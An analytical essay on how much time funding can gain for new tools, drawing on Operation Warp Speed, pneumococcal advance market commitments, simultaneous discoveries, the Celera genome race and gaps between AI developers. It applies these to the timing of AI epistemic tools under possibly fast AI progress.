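Money could not shorten every step. Each final trial had to wait until enough volunteers caught the disease, and regulators looked at about two months of safety data after the second dose. Shortages also slowed production, and one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that normally took a week. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. The programme's scientific head, Moncef Slaoui, had predicted a few hundred million by the end of 2020, a forecast BioCentury describes as too optimistic by a factor of ten.

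### What would have happened anyway

The pandemic would have sped up vaccine development even without Operation Warp Speed. Companies began work in January 2020, and the first human trials had started by the end of March, weeks before the programme existed. Infections were so common that large trials could produce results quickly, and regulators had strong reasons to move fast. Past timelines are therefore the wrong baseline for judging how much time the programme saved. Sceptics of Slaoui's timetable noted that no vaccine against a new pathogen had ever taken less than four years, and D'Souza and colleagues write that the programme cut a typical ten-year timeline to ten months.

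The science was also ready. The basic mRNA technology was already years old. D'Souza and colleagues add that companies drew on a decade of publicly funded research into coronaviruses, mRNA delivery and protein stabilisation, and that vaccines could not have been delivered so quickly without it. The $18 billion excludes all of this spending.

Pfizer's vaccine is the best evidence about the default path. The company took no federal money for development, but in July 2020 it agreed to sell the US government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Moderna, a much smaller company, received nearly $1 billion in federal development money. Both companies began their final trials on 27 July, and regulators authorised the two vaccines a week apart in December. If Moderna had dropped out for lack of money, Americans would still have had an mRNA vaccine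 that month.

Without the programme, however, far fewer doses would have been available, because Moderna was due to provide about half of the early supply. The guaranteed order may also have led Pfizer to build more capacity, though it is hard to know how much more. The programme therefore probably did little to speed up the first authorised vaccine, but it allowed most people to get one sooner.

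### Estimates of the months saved

The economists Kevin Murphy, Tomas Philipson and Robert Topel gave the most quoted figure in an interview reposted in Tartan Marine's *How Chicago Economics is Helping End a Pandemic* (2021). They said the public was getting vaccines at least six months earlier than expected, and valued this at about $1.8 trillion, or $300 billion a month. They measured the six months against what people expected, not what would have happened without the programme, so if forecasters had been too pessimistic about vaccines in general, the programme didn't cause all of the gain.

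Philipson, Ling and colleagues (2025) later estimated what COVID-19 vaccines and treatments were worth to the United States in their first year of wide use. They counted $371.6 billion for at least 699,110 years of life saved and $933.1 billion for the economic activity that resumed. These figures compare having the products with not having them at all. In *The Truth About Operation Warp Speed* (RealClearHealth, 2025), Philipson, a White House economic adviser when the programme began, credits the programme with the whole amount. That would be right only if nobody else would have supplied any vaccines or treatments that year. If the programme gained three months and the benefits came evenly through the year, it would account for about a quarter of the total, or $330 billion.

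*Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) notes that companies typically install commercial-scale capacity only after a vaccine has proved safe and effective, which delays large-scale vaccination by at least six months. A programme that persuades every company to build early could avoid the whole delay. Operation Warp Speed probably saved less time, since Pfizer might have built some capacity at its own risk without the programme, and many other governments also signed advance contracts.

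If the programme brought mass supply forward by one to six months (a guess consistent with this evidence), each month gained cost between about $2 billion and $18 billion. D'Souza and colleagues cite a forecast that the pandemic would do the United States $16 trillion of harm, or $26 billion a day. At that rate, the programme paid for itself if it ended the pandemic one day sooner. Bringing the first doses forward by a day achieves much less, because they reach only a small part of the population.

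The programme did not stay fast. Slaoui left in February 2021, and D'Souza and colleagues describe a quick return to ordinary bureaucracy and a slow response to new variants. They think missions like this depend on exceptions that people can't keep making for long.

### How to put a value on earlier supply

Castillo and colleagues estimate how much harm the pandemic does each month and how much of it a given amount of vaccination prevents. They base the monthly harm on an International Monetary Fund estimate that the pandemic would cost the world $12 trillion in output over two years, or $500 billion a month. They double this to $1 trillion to allow for deaths, illness and lost schooling. This seems cautious, since two other estimates come to $2.6 trillion and $3.5 trillion a month when scaled up to the whole world.

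For the effect of vaccination, they assume that countries start with the people most at risk. Vaccinating the first quarter of a population prevents 40 to 60% of the harm, and vaccinating 70% prevents all of it. As they explain in *Supplementary Materials for Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021), they then add up the benefit over 24 months and four groups of countries, from rich to poor:

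total benefit = sum of (monthly harm × share of harm prevented at that month's level of vaccination)

Their central case assumes that factories can make 3 billion courses a year, a course being all the doses one person needs. Half of this capacity is ready in January 2021 and the rest in April. The benefit is $17.4 trillion, compared with $24 trillion if the whole world had been immune from the first day.

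They calculate that having all the factories ready in January, three months sooner than in the central case, would be worth another $1.3 trillion, which is easy to check by hand. Full capacity is 250 million courses a month, so running at half capacity for three months loses 375 million courses. The factories need a month and a half to make these up, so from April onwards every vaccination happens a month and a half later than it could have. If vaccination had started a month and a half late, the world would have suffered another month and a half of harm, worth $1.5 trillion. Starting at half capacity does a little less harm, because some of the people most at risk are vaccinated in those three months. Building the second half of the factories three months sooner therefore brings widespread immunity only a month and a half sooner.

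The table shows their results for different amounts of capacity, on the same schedule.

| Capacity (courses a year) | Benefit over 24 months | Months until 70% of the world has had the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $10.5 trillion | 66.0 |
| 2 billion | $15.0 trillion | 33.7 |
| 3 billion | $17.4 trillion | 23.0 |
| 4 billion | $18.8 trillion | 17.6 |
| 5 billion | $19.7 trillion | 14.4 |

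Going from 3 billion to 4 billion courses brings the 70% date forward by more than five months but adds only $1.4 trillion in value, or about $260 billion per month. In the example of the earlier factories, each month was worth nearly $900 billion. Earlier factories bring vaccination forward for everyone, while extra capacity mostly helps the last people to get the vaccine, and by then most of the harm, as the model measures it, has already gone.

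Castillo and colleagues published their estimates in March 2021 to argue for building still more capacity. Adding capacity for another billion courses a year to the central case would be worth $989 billion if it were ready in April and $576 billion if ready in July. That is at least $576 per course of annual capacity, when producers were selling courses at $6 to $40. The price of a course isn't the cost of the capacity to make it, but the gap is large enough that this hardly matters.

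The model holds the monthly harm constant for two years, which overstates the value of extra capacity because people would have gained some immunity from infection. But it also assumes far more capacity than existed, which understates that value because an extra factory is worth more when capacity is lower. Factories in early 2021 were running at only 0.5 to 0.7 billion courses a year.

The model also can't show how much capacity the government contracts added. Alex Tabarrok, one of the economists on the paper, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021) that advance commitments were worth $2.4 trillion if they had raised capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion courses. He put government spending on vaccines at perhaps $20 billion, which would be worthwhile if there was a 1% chance that it caused the increase. Tabarrok is not a neutral judge, since he and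 several of his co-authors had urged governments to spend this money. According to his testimony in Mercatus Center's *Vaccinations and the Economic Recovery in 2021*, they had wanted the world to spend about $150 billion on roughly 18 vaccines.

### A promised price for pneumococcal vaccines

An advance market commitment is a promise to subsidise purchases of a future product if it meets agreed standards. In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) review the first one, which they helped to design. It was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and the scheme opened in 2009 under Gavi, an organisation that buys vaccines for poor countries.

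Companies competed for ten-year contracts to sell the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. Donors expected to need 200 million doses a year, and each company's share of the fund depended on the share of those doses it promised to supply. A company that promised 30 million doses a year could claim 15% of the fund, or $225 million, paid as an extra amount on its first sales. If the fund had simply paid a subsidy per dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly. In 2021, Castillo and colleagues recommended contracts for capacity instead of doses for a similar reason.

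In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, and they later increased their commitments. By 2016 the vaccine was in use in 60 of the 73 eligible countries, and yearly deliveries had passed 160 million doses, enough for more than 50 million children. By 2018 nearly half of the children in the eligible countries had received the full course, a higher share than in the rest of the world. The price fell to $2.90, and a third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine has saved about 700,000 lives.

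To estimate how much the commitment contributed, they compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the one for rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi supported both over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an advance commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine, which also had worse shortages. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer children would have received it, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

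Taken at face value, $1.5 billion for five years saved is $25 million a month, but Kremer and colleagues don't claim that the commitment caused the whole difference. They write that they lack a valid counterfactual, since nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without the commitment, or at what price. The comparison rests on one other vaccine. It also measures Gavi's countries against the world average, which they can catch up with partly because other countries are slow. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of the paper, suggested testing how robust the estimates are. Kremer and colleagues argue instead that the vaccine is such good value, at about $83 for each year of healthy life, that the commitment was worthwhile if there was even a small chance it sped up adoption.

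The commitment probably did little to bring forward the invention. A pneumococcal vaccine for the strains common in rich countries already existed, and vaccines for the strains in poor countries were in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge. Their money mainly bought factory capacity and access for poor countries, so it brought forward the use date much more than the capability date. A commitment meant to spur a distant invention would need a different design. For example, Kremer and colleagues note that splitting the fund among several suppliers keeps later prices down but weakens the reward for being first.

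Use still lagged in some places. Countries had to pay 20 cents a dose, and India, the largest of them, started only in 2017 and in only five states. Kremer and colleagues calculate that dropping the charge would have been worthwhile if it had raised the number of vaccinated children by about 5%, and that full adoption in India could have raised it by 53%. They don't know whether the charge caused India's slow adoption.

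### What epistemic tools could borrow

Running steps in parallel would probably save the most time when an institution is slower than the developers. Suppose a ministry needs nine months to build a forecasting tool for its own documents, six months for a security review and three months to train its staff. Done one after another, these steps take 18 months. If the review and training start while engineers are still building, the tool could be in use after nine or ten months. The ministry might review and train for a tool that doesn't work, but that would cost far less than an unused vaccine factory.

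Preparing capacity in advance also helps with epistemic tools, but the capacity needed is different. Software can be copied at almost no cost, so there is no equivalent of the months that companies spent making vaccine doses. Delays are more likely to come from getting computing power, checked data or an office with a budget. A team can prepare all three before general models are good enough and release its tool soon after they are.

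The part of vaccine funding that carries over best to AI tools may be the guaranteed buyer, which IARPA's forecasting programme lacked. A donor could promise to pay half the cost of an AI fact checker for a hundred local newspapers if the tool passed an accuracy test and the newspapers paid the other half. Kremer and colleagues see this kind of shared payment as a market test, which stops donors from spending money on a product that meets the specification but that nobody wants. They think the test matters more when the product is still far off. The donor should also pay for use instead of licences, or the newspapers may accept a cheap tool and ignore it.

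### Where the comparison fails

Vaccine donors could write their promise into a contract because a trial can show clearly whether a vaccine works. In trials, the two vaccines that US regulators authorised in December 2020 prevented about 95% of cases. Forecasting tools can also be scored, but a donor who promised to pay for a good AI adviser on ethics would have to appoint someone to decide what "good" means.

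Governments also knew they needed a vaccine, and were losing enormous sums every week without one. Few officials feel such a need for better forecasts, and hardly anyone in the US intelligence agencies asked for them. D'Souza and colleagues think programmes like Operation Warp Speed suit concrete, urgent technical problems of national importance. They give the War on Drugs as an example of a problem that technology alone can't solve.

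Finally, everyone needed much the same product. Any authorised vaccine would do for a nurse or a teacher, so six companies could compete to serve the same people. A ministry, a newspaper and an AI company need different epistemic tools, and paying six teams to build the newspaper's fact checker wouldn't get the ministry its own tool any sooner. A funder could instead choose a narrower tool that many governments need, such as one that forecasts cost overruns on public building projects, where outcomes are easy to check. But that tool would help with only a small share of the decisions that people hope AI will improve.

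## Races and repeated discoveries: how soon the second arrival comes

The second COVID-19 vaccine won US authorisation a week after the first, so the first brought the earliest doses forward by only about a week. Similarly, if someone else would soon have supplied an equally good epistemic tool to the same people, the first team can't have gained more time than the gap between the two arrivals.

The date a rival finished is an uncertain guide to when it would have finished if it had been working alone, but discoveries that people made without knowing of each other's work partly avoid this problem.

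### Lists of simultaneous discoveries

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace did the same with the theory of natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* and argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it.

The sociologist Robert Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber later studied 264 cases. Merton reported in 1961 that the discoveries came within a year of each other in about a fifth of the cases and at least ten years apart in about a third. The typical gap was therefore between one and ten years. Even when two people certainly made the same discovery, the second often came too late for anyone who needed it within a few years.

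Such lists are a poor sample of discoveries in general. Critics said Ogburn and Thomas were vague about what counts as the same idea, according to an article by management researcher Michaël Bikard in INSEAD Knowledge. Historians notice near-ties because they cause famous quarrels over who was first. A discovery that nobody repeated has no second date, so it can't appear on the lists, which makes the gaps look shorter than they are. But the lists also leave out people who were a month from finishing when they read that someone else had made the discovery first, which makes the gaps look longer.

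Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that a discovery is inevitable only if enough competent people work on it. Historians usually know who succeeded but not how many others tried and failed. If a funder cuts back to one team to avoid duplication, the discovery may not come for a long time. Merton also pointed out that scientists often overlook a discovery until someone makes it again, so the second arrival can be the one people use.

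### Races to solve the same protein

Journals require structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, to upload each structure to a public database, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The database hides the structure until release, usually two to six months later, and releases even unpublished ones after a year. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the upload and release dates to find teams that had finished the same or a very similar protein before they could see each other's results.

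They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all 67,297 projects. In one, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine uploaded its structure in March 2013, a week before Leiden. The database released Irvine's structure on 19 June and Leiden's on 21 August. Irvine had worked on the project for at least six months, and other biologists got the structure nine weeks sooner as a result.

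Hill and Stein's method can find only short gaps. It counts a race only if the second team uploaded its structure before the database released the first. The database releases everything within a year of upload, so the second structure can't come out more than about a year after the first. The study is good evidence of how often teams race, but not of how long the world would usually wait for a replacement.

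Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected data but not yet uploaded a structure when a rival's came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer to get from data to upload than teams whose rivals beat them at the last moment. They often extended the work to cover what the protein does, and some used the winner's structure to help solve their own. Their finishing dates therefore don't show when they would have finished without a rival. Teams that gave up before uploading anything left no record in the database.

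### Discoveries that nobody was about to repeat

Matt Clancy's research review *How common is independent discovery?*, published on New Things Under the Sun, estimates that 2 to 3% of academic papers have a near-simultaneous twin. The estimate draws on an earlier version of the protein study and a 1966 survey in which 1.2% of academics said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If the academics were on average halfway through a project when surveyed, the risk of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5%.

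Clancy uses this to estimate how long the world would wait if a scientist dropped an idea. Suppose a project takes a year, others have a 2 to 3% chance of publishing the idea in that time, and the chance stays the same every year. Then the chance that nobody publishes it in the next 20 years is 54 to 67%. The table shows the same calculation for other yearly chances.

| Chance per year that someone else succeeds | Years until a second arrival is more likely than not | Chance of no second arrival in 20 years |
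|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 82% |
| 2.5% | 27 | 60% |
| 10% | 6.6 | 12% |
| 50% | 1 | almost zero |

The yearly chance of a second discovery depends heavily on whether people can see in advance that an idea matters. Papers on proteins that teams raced to solve received about 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other proteins. Clancy suggests that the yearly chance might be 10% for an important idea, instead of 2 to 3%, and concludes that many people could discover a field's main ideas but few would find its details. Discoveries whose importance people recognise only afterwards depend most on their first discoverer.

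Wars and political divisions provide a rough test, because they stop scientists from reading one another's work. During the First World War, the share of citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' paper titles became less alike each year. During the Cold War, a problem stumped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis for 20 years, until he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy doesn't know whether the most important results also took that long to cross the Iron Curtain.

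*Postmature scientific discovery?* (Zuckerman and Lederberg, 1986) describes a discovery that came decades after it was possible. In 1946 Joshua Lederberg and Edward Tatum found that bacteria can exchange genes, a form of sexual reproduction. A suitable technique existed by 1908, but most bacteriologists believed that bacteria reproduce only by dividing and treated signs of variation as contamination. Bacteriologists mainly studied disease and geneticists mainly studied larger organisms, so the question belonged to neither field.

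The experiment was quick. Lederberg arrived at Tatum's laboratory in March 1946 and saw the exchange by early May. As a medical student, he could risk a failure that might have hurt someone who needed to publish, and Tatum had enough other projects to take the gamble. Lederberg was not a neutral judge of how overdue his own discovery was. With the techniques of the time, the exchange showed up in only 5% of strains, so an earlier attempt could easily have failed. Still, a few months of work may have brought the discovery forward by years, because nobody else was likely to do it.

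### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The public Human Genome Project began in October 1990 and planned to read the three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of DNA-sequencing machines announced a company, later called Celera, that planned to do it in three years for about a tenth of the money. Celera would break the whole genome into random fragments, read them, and assemble them by computer, while the public project first mapped larger pieces.

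The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, responded within days by promising to double its funding for the public project's British centre. That autumn the public project brought its finishing date forward by two years and set a date for a rough draft.

| Stage | Original plan | Plan after Celera entered | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough draft | no official target | end of 2001, later moved to spring 2000 | June 2000 |
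| Finished sequence | 2005 | end of 2003 | April 2003 |

The public Human Genome Project and Celera announced their draft sequences together at the White House on 26 June 2000 and published them in the same week of February 2001. The public project finished its sequence about two and a half years ahead of the original schedule.

Celera was responsible for only part of the two and a half years gained. The public project's five-year plan was due for renewal in 1998 anyway. Faster machines were arriving, and both sides bought them from Celera's parent company. Two leaders of the public effort, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had also proposed in 1995 to finish years early by accepting slightly lower accuracy. Celera might have brought the finished sequence forward by between a few months and two years. Its effect on the draft is clearer, because the public project moved the draft's target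 date forward by about a year and a half within months of setting it.

The gap between the two drafts of the human genome was zero days, but this probably understates how much earlier each project brought a draft. Without Celera as a rival, the public project would probably have been slower, because it would have had less reason to hurry. Celera would also have been slower without the public project, whose data it used in its own assembly.

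A new entrant can bring a result forward by making an existing team work faster, which is the opposite of crowding out. For epistemic tools, this could make a small project worthwhile even if a larger company is certain to overtake it. However, in a companion study of protein structures, Hill and Stein found that competition to publish first leads scientists to rush and produce lower-quality work.

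### What the first arrival leaves behind

The public genome project put its data online within a day, for anyone to use. Celera sold access to companies and let academics use its data only if they agreed not to redistribute it. Celera's control over any one gene lasted about two years at most, because it ended when the public project sequenced the same gene, which happened by 2003 at the latest.

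The economist Heidi Williams compared later research on genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001 with research on genes that were public from the start. She estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later scientific research and product development, such as genetic tests, by 20 to 30%. The difference remained in 2009, years after the restrictions had ended.

Williams allowed for how much scientists had published on each gene before, since the Celera genes might have been less interesting to begin with. The result may depend on how Celera restricted its data. In a later study, Bhaven Sampat and Williams found that patents on human genes had, on average, little effect on follow-on research. Researchers can read a patent freely, but they had to accept Celera's terms before they could see its data.

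Who arrives first can therefore matter long after the second tool appears. Suppose a company releases a fact checker a year before a charity does, and lets outsiders use its database of checked claims only under a restrictive licence. Researchers may start their projects elsewhere during that year and not come back when the charity publishes its own data. If the charity is first, researchers get a year of open access, and perhaps produce some lasting research that the licence would have discouraged. People may also come to trust an early tool and be hard to win over to a later one.

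The losing teams in Hill and Stein's races still received about 44% of the citations that went to the two papers. An unknown laboratory that beat a highly regarded one received only 46%. A tool from a little-known group could likewise be first and still lose most of its users to a famous company's later version.

### How soon AI developers catch up

AI developers release models often, and anyone can compare their scores, so the gaps between them are easier to measure. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it reported that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average, or around 7 points. It reports that since January 2026 they have trailed closed models by four months, or 8 points. Closed models are those whose developers don't release the weights.

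The lag is longer on some individual skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for working out furniture assembly from photographs, in a test published in September 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber tasks in October. These newer figures come from different tests, and the furniture test uses only 60 photos from three builds, so they don't show that the overall lag has grown.

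The apparent lag also depends on when one measures it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) uses a different index and measures the time from when a closed model first reached each open model's score to the open model's release. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. When GLM-5.2 came out, the best closed model scored 60. If the next better open model came four months later, people who could use only open models would be 7.4 months behind just before it arrived, and about 5.4 months behind on average over those four months.

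Closed models overtake one another even faster. Epoch has put the median time a model stays at the top of its index since early 2024 at about seven weeks. This figure may overstate how quickly rivals catch up, because the new leader sometimes comes from the same company, or understate it, because a rival can match a model without beating it.

The gap between the first and second developer is a good estimate of the time gained only if the second would have arrived on the same date without the first. Followers learn from leaders' products and papers, and some train their models on the outputs of better ones. Without the leader, they might have been slower, as Meta might have been without OpenAI's work on RLHF. Each leading company may therefore bring AI forward by more than these gaps of a few weeks or months.

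The time gained from a first release also depends on which later models a user can accept. Suppose one company releases a capable closed model on 1 January, a rival matches it on 19 February, and an open-weight model matches it on 1 May. A newspaper that can use any of the three gains at most seven weeks from the first company's release, if the other developers worked independently. A ministry that must run models on its own computers has to wait until 1 May whether or not the first company exists, unless the open model's developer learned something from that company. If the ministry also needs a model small enough for ordinary hardware, it may wait longer. Epoch found in August 2025 that such models matched the frontier within a year or less.

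### Why a neglected tool may have a longer gap

AI companies catch up with each other quickly partly because many of them want the same general abilities, can check their progress on public tests, and expect to make money. Forecasting on ordinary short-range questions now meets all three conditions, so a specialised system's lead lasts only months. An aid to ethical reasoning has no agreed test and few obvious buyers. Its importance may also be hard to see until somebody builds a good one, and Clancy expects few backup discoverers in such cases.

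Suppose four other teams are working independently on a tool, each with a 20% chance of finishing in any given year. There is a 59% chance that at least one of them finishes within a year, and a second arrival becomes more likely than not after about nine months. With only one other team, that takes about three years. A funder who adds a team should expect to gain months at most in the first case, but might gain years in the second.

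A funder can check roughly which field a tool is in by asking who has a prototype, who is hiring, and whether any buyer has asked for it, though some of this information will be missing. In a survey by Hill and Stein, structural biologists put their chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. If builders of AI tools are as pessimistic, they may avoid projects that nobody else is close to finishing. They could also underestimate the competition, since companies have good reasons to hide their plans.

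Long gaps in the history of science may also be a poor guide to AI tools, because general models keep making every tool easier to build. Suppose nobody is working on an ethical adviser and the chance of someone else building one is 5% in the first year. If the chance stayed at 5% a year, it would take 13 or 14 years for a second arrival to become more likely than not. If the chance doubled every year because cheaper and better AI let more people build one, that would happen during the fourth year. AI can improve quickly even at tasks that few companies are likely to have targeted. On Epoch's flat-pack furniture test, the best scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

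If a neglected tool depends on something people have to provide, such as records of how experts reasoned, the second version could still arrive several years after the first, even while models improve quickly. But a long gap does little good if the intended users don't want the tool, as with crowd forecasts in the US intelligence agencies.

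## What a month gained is worth when AI progress is very fast

In the vaccine estimates, a month gained was worth the harm that the pandemic did in that month. A month gained on an epistemic tool has no comparable measure, and its value depends on what happens during the month. Some researchers expect far more to happen in a month once AI systems do most research.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably drive as much technological progress in a decade as a century would bring at the recent average rate. The decade would begin soon after AI systems could collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires. To illustrate the pace, they imagine the years after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project started, and President Kennedy would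 have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum over Cuba.

They estimate that the world would need about 21 times as many researchers to make progress ten times as fast, because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. It would then need 40% more every year, because new ideas get harder to find. In total, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year after it matches the human total, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

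But research also needs physical experiments, some of which have to wait for the results of others. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a model, credited to Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers gradually run out of useful work to do in parallel. In that model, ten million times the effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They accept that the case is then no longer clear, but still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, partly because fields such as mathematics and computer science need few experiments.

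People and institutions would speed up much less than technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Even in the rush of 2020, US regulators held their key meeting on Pfizer's vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. A rule requiring 15 days' public notice may have caused the delay.

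### Whether the speed-up has begun

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. He attributed this mainly to AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI. Three months earlier, he had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models were already writing most of the code at major AI companies. In November, Forethought pointed to another cause, which is that some models now keep improving when given far more computing power per task than they ever used in training.

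There are also reasons for doubt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei said that AI could not yet build its own successor without human intervention and understanding, though it might be able to soon. Writing code faster may not help much if the bottleneck is deciding what to try. According to a short summary of his interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks AI research still needs breakthroughs that automated experiments can't supply. The forecasting tournament scores show no clear speed-up either, though they are too noisy to rule one out.

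There is decent evidence, mostly from people inside AI companies, that AI research has become faster, but much less evidence that technology in general has. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan a range of work to suit different dates. The calculations below compare today's speed with a world where everything technical happens four times faster. The factor of four is arbitrary and well below the tenfold speed-up that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

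### Which comes first, the tool or the danger

Forethought cares about small gains because they could change the order of events. Suppose AI systems will at some point become able to mislead voters on a large scale, and a trusted fact checker would prevent most of the damage if it were in use by then. Gaining a few months matters only if the fact checker would otherwise have been late by no more than that.

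If the default gap is the date of the tool minus the date of the danger, then:

chance that a gain of t months changes the order = chance that the default gap lies between 0 and t

Suppose our uncertainty about the gap between the tool's arrival and the danger's follows a bell curve with an average of zero, so that each is equally likely to come first, and a standard deviation of 12 months. Getting the tool three months earlier then has about a 10% chance of changing the order. There is a 50% chance that the tool would have come first anyway, and a 40% chance that the danger still comes first.

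Gaining one month has a 3.3% chance of changing the order. In the staffing example, gaining a month took between 50 and 400 person-years. At 400, the work is worthwhile if having the tool in time is worth more than about 12,000 person-years, or six years' work by the whole invented field of 2,000 people. At 50, the threshold is about 1,500 person-years.

If everything runs four times faster, an event that was 12 months away is three months away, and the standard deviation of the gap falls from 12 months to three. If the team still gains three months, the probability of changing the order rises to 34%. Each month gained is worth four times as much, because four times as much happens in it.

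### Why a technical lead shrinks

In the rising-curve model, if general models improve four times faster, the same added performance gives a lead only a quarter as long. The nine-month lead in AI forecasting would fall to just over two months, and a three-month lead would fall to about three weeks. With a standard deviation of three months, a three-week gain has a 10% chance of changing the order.

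In the fast world, each month gained with scaffolds is worth four times as much as in the slow one but also costs four times as much, so a dollar spent on scaffolds does the same amount of good in both.

A team could keep its three-month lead if it used the faster AI to add four times as much performance. But rivals with enough computing power could do the same, and a small charity is unlikely to outcompete them.

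But a head start keeps its value in work limited by how fast people can act. If a ministry trains its staff and finishes its security review three months early, it stays three months ahead however much general models improve in the meantime. A newspaper that has already tested a fact checker for a year, or a group that has already recorded a year of researchers' discussions, also keeps its lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that US and British civil servants in sensitive areas can't easily use the most powerful publicly available AI models. Governments could revise the rules that restrict access, negotiate confidentiality agreements with AI companies and start training people now.

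Delays in adopting new models also matter more when progress is fast. If general forecasting models gain 0.9 points a month, a ministry that always uses six-month-old models is about 5 points behind the best ones. If progress is four times as fast, the ministry is almost 22 points behind, unless accuracy reaches a ceiling first.

We don't know whether AI progress will become very fast. If we give it a 50% chance, three months gained through human-paced work has about a 22% chance of changing the order, compared with 10% for a performance gain worth three months today.

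### When the order is hardly in doubt

The table drops the model's earlier assumption that the tool and the danger are equally likely to come first. It shows the chance that a team changes which comes first when the tool would, on average, have arrived before or after the danger. The default dates are given at today's speed. In the fast world, they and the standard deviation both shrink fourfold. The middle column also applies to a technical lead in the fast world, because that lead shrinks with everything else.

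| Default date of the tool, on average | Three months gained, today's speed | Three months gained, four times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months before the danger | 1% | 2% |
| 12 months before | 5% | 14% |
| Same time | 10% | 34% |
| 12 months after | 7% | 34% |
| 24 months after | 2% | 14% |
| 36 months after | 0.2% | 2% |

A funder should therefore be wary of funding tools that companies are about to release or that would arrive far too late even with help. Delivering a tool two years and nine months late instead of three years late achieves almost nothing at today's pace of AI progress.

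The table also assumes that AI progress speeds up the tool as much as the danger. Suppose both are due in three years, but half of the tool's schedule is collecting records and earning trust, which nobody can hurry. At four times the speed, the danger arrives in nine months. The tool still needs four and a half months of technical work and 18 months of human work, so it arrives more than a year too late, and gaining three months would hardly help. Because the human work takes just as long when AI progress is faster, it has to start well before the speed-up.

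A tool also takes time to become useful. Suppose that the fact checker and the danger are equally likely to come first, but newspapers need six months to start using the fact checker properly. At today's speed, they have a 31% chance of being ready before the danger arrives. If everything except the newspapers runs four times faster, the chance falls to 2%. Removing the six-month delay would raise it to 50% in either case, a gain of 19 percentage points at today's speed and 48 at the faster speed.

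Some of the uncertainty may not shrink either. The 12-month standard deviation might combine 10.4 months from technical uncertainty with six from uncertainty about when an institution will act (variances add, not standard deviations). At four times the speed, the technical part falls to 2.6 months, the institutional part stays at six, and the total is about 6.5. Three months of human-paced gain then changes the order with a probability of 18% instead of 34%. The three-week technical lead changes it with a probability of 5%, half the probability at today's speed.

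Some dangers don't arrive on a single date. If AI-written fraud does roughly the same harm every month for years, a tool that comes three months sooner prevents three more months of harm, and it doesn't matter much whether the tool or the fraud came first. The ordering model suits events that are hard to reverse, such as an election, a treaty or a seizure of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an unusual number of these in a short time, which is why they think even a few months could be enormously useful.

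### Spend now or wait for cheap research

If AI systems will soon do research cheaply, a donor might do better to save the money until then. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money during very fast AI progress instead of before it. They think a donor who takes this prospect seriously could plausibly expect investments to grow 10 to 100 times. AI workers would also remove the difficulty of hiring people, which now makes it hard for organisations to grow.

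According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill's draft estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. The reply puts the share at 30 to 50%. One reason is that people who expect fast AI progress have already invested in AI. If those investments do as well as MacAskill hopes, these people will also have a lot of money to give away, and an extra dollar will matter less.

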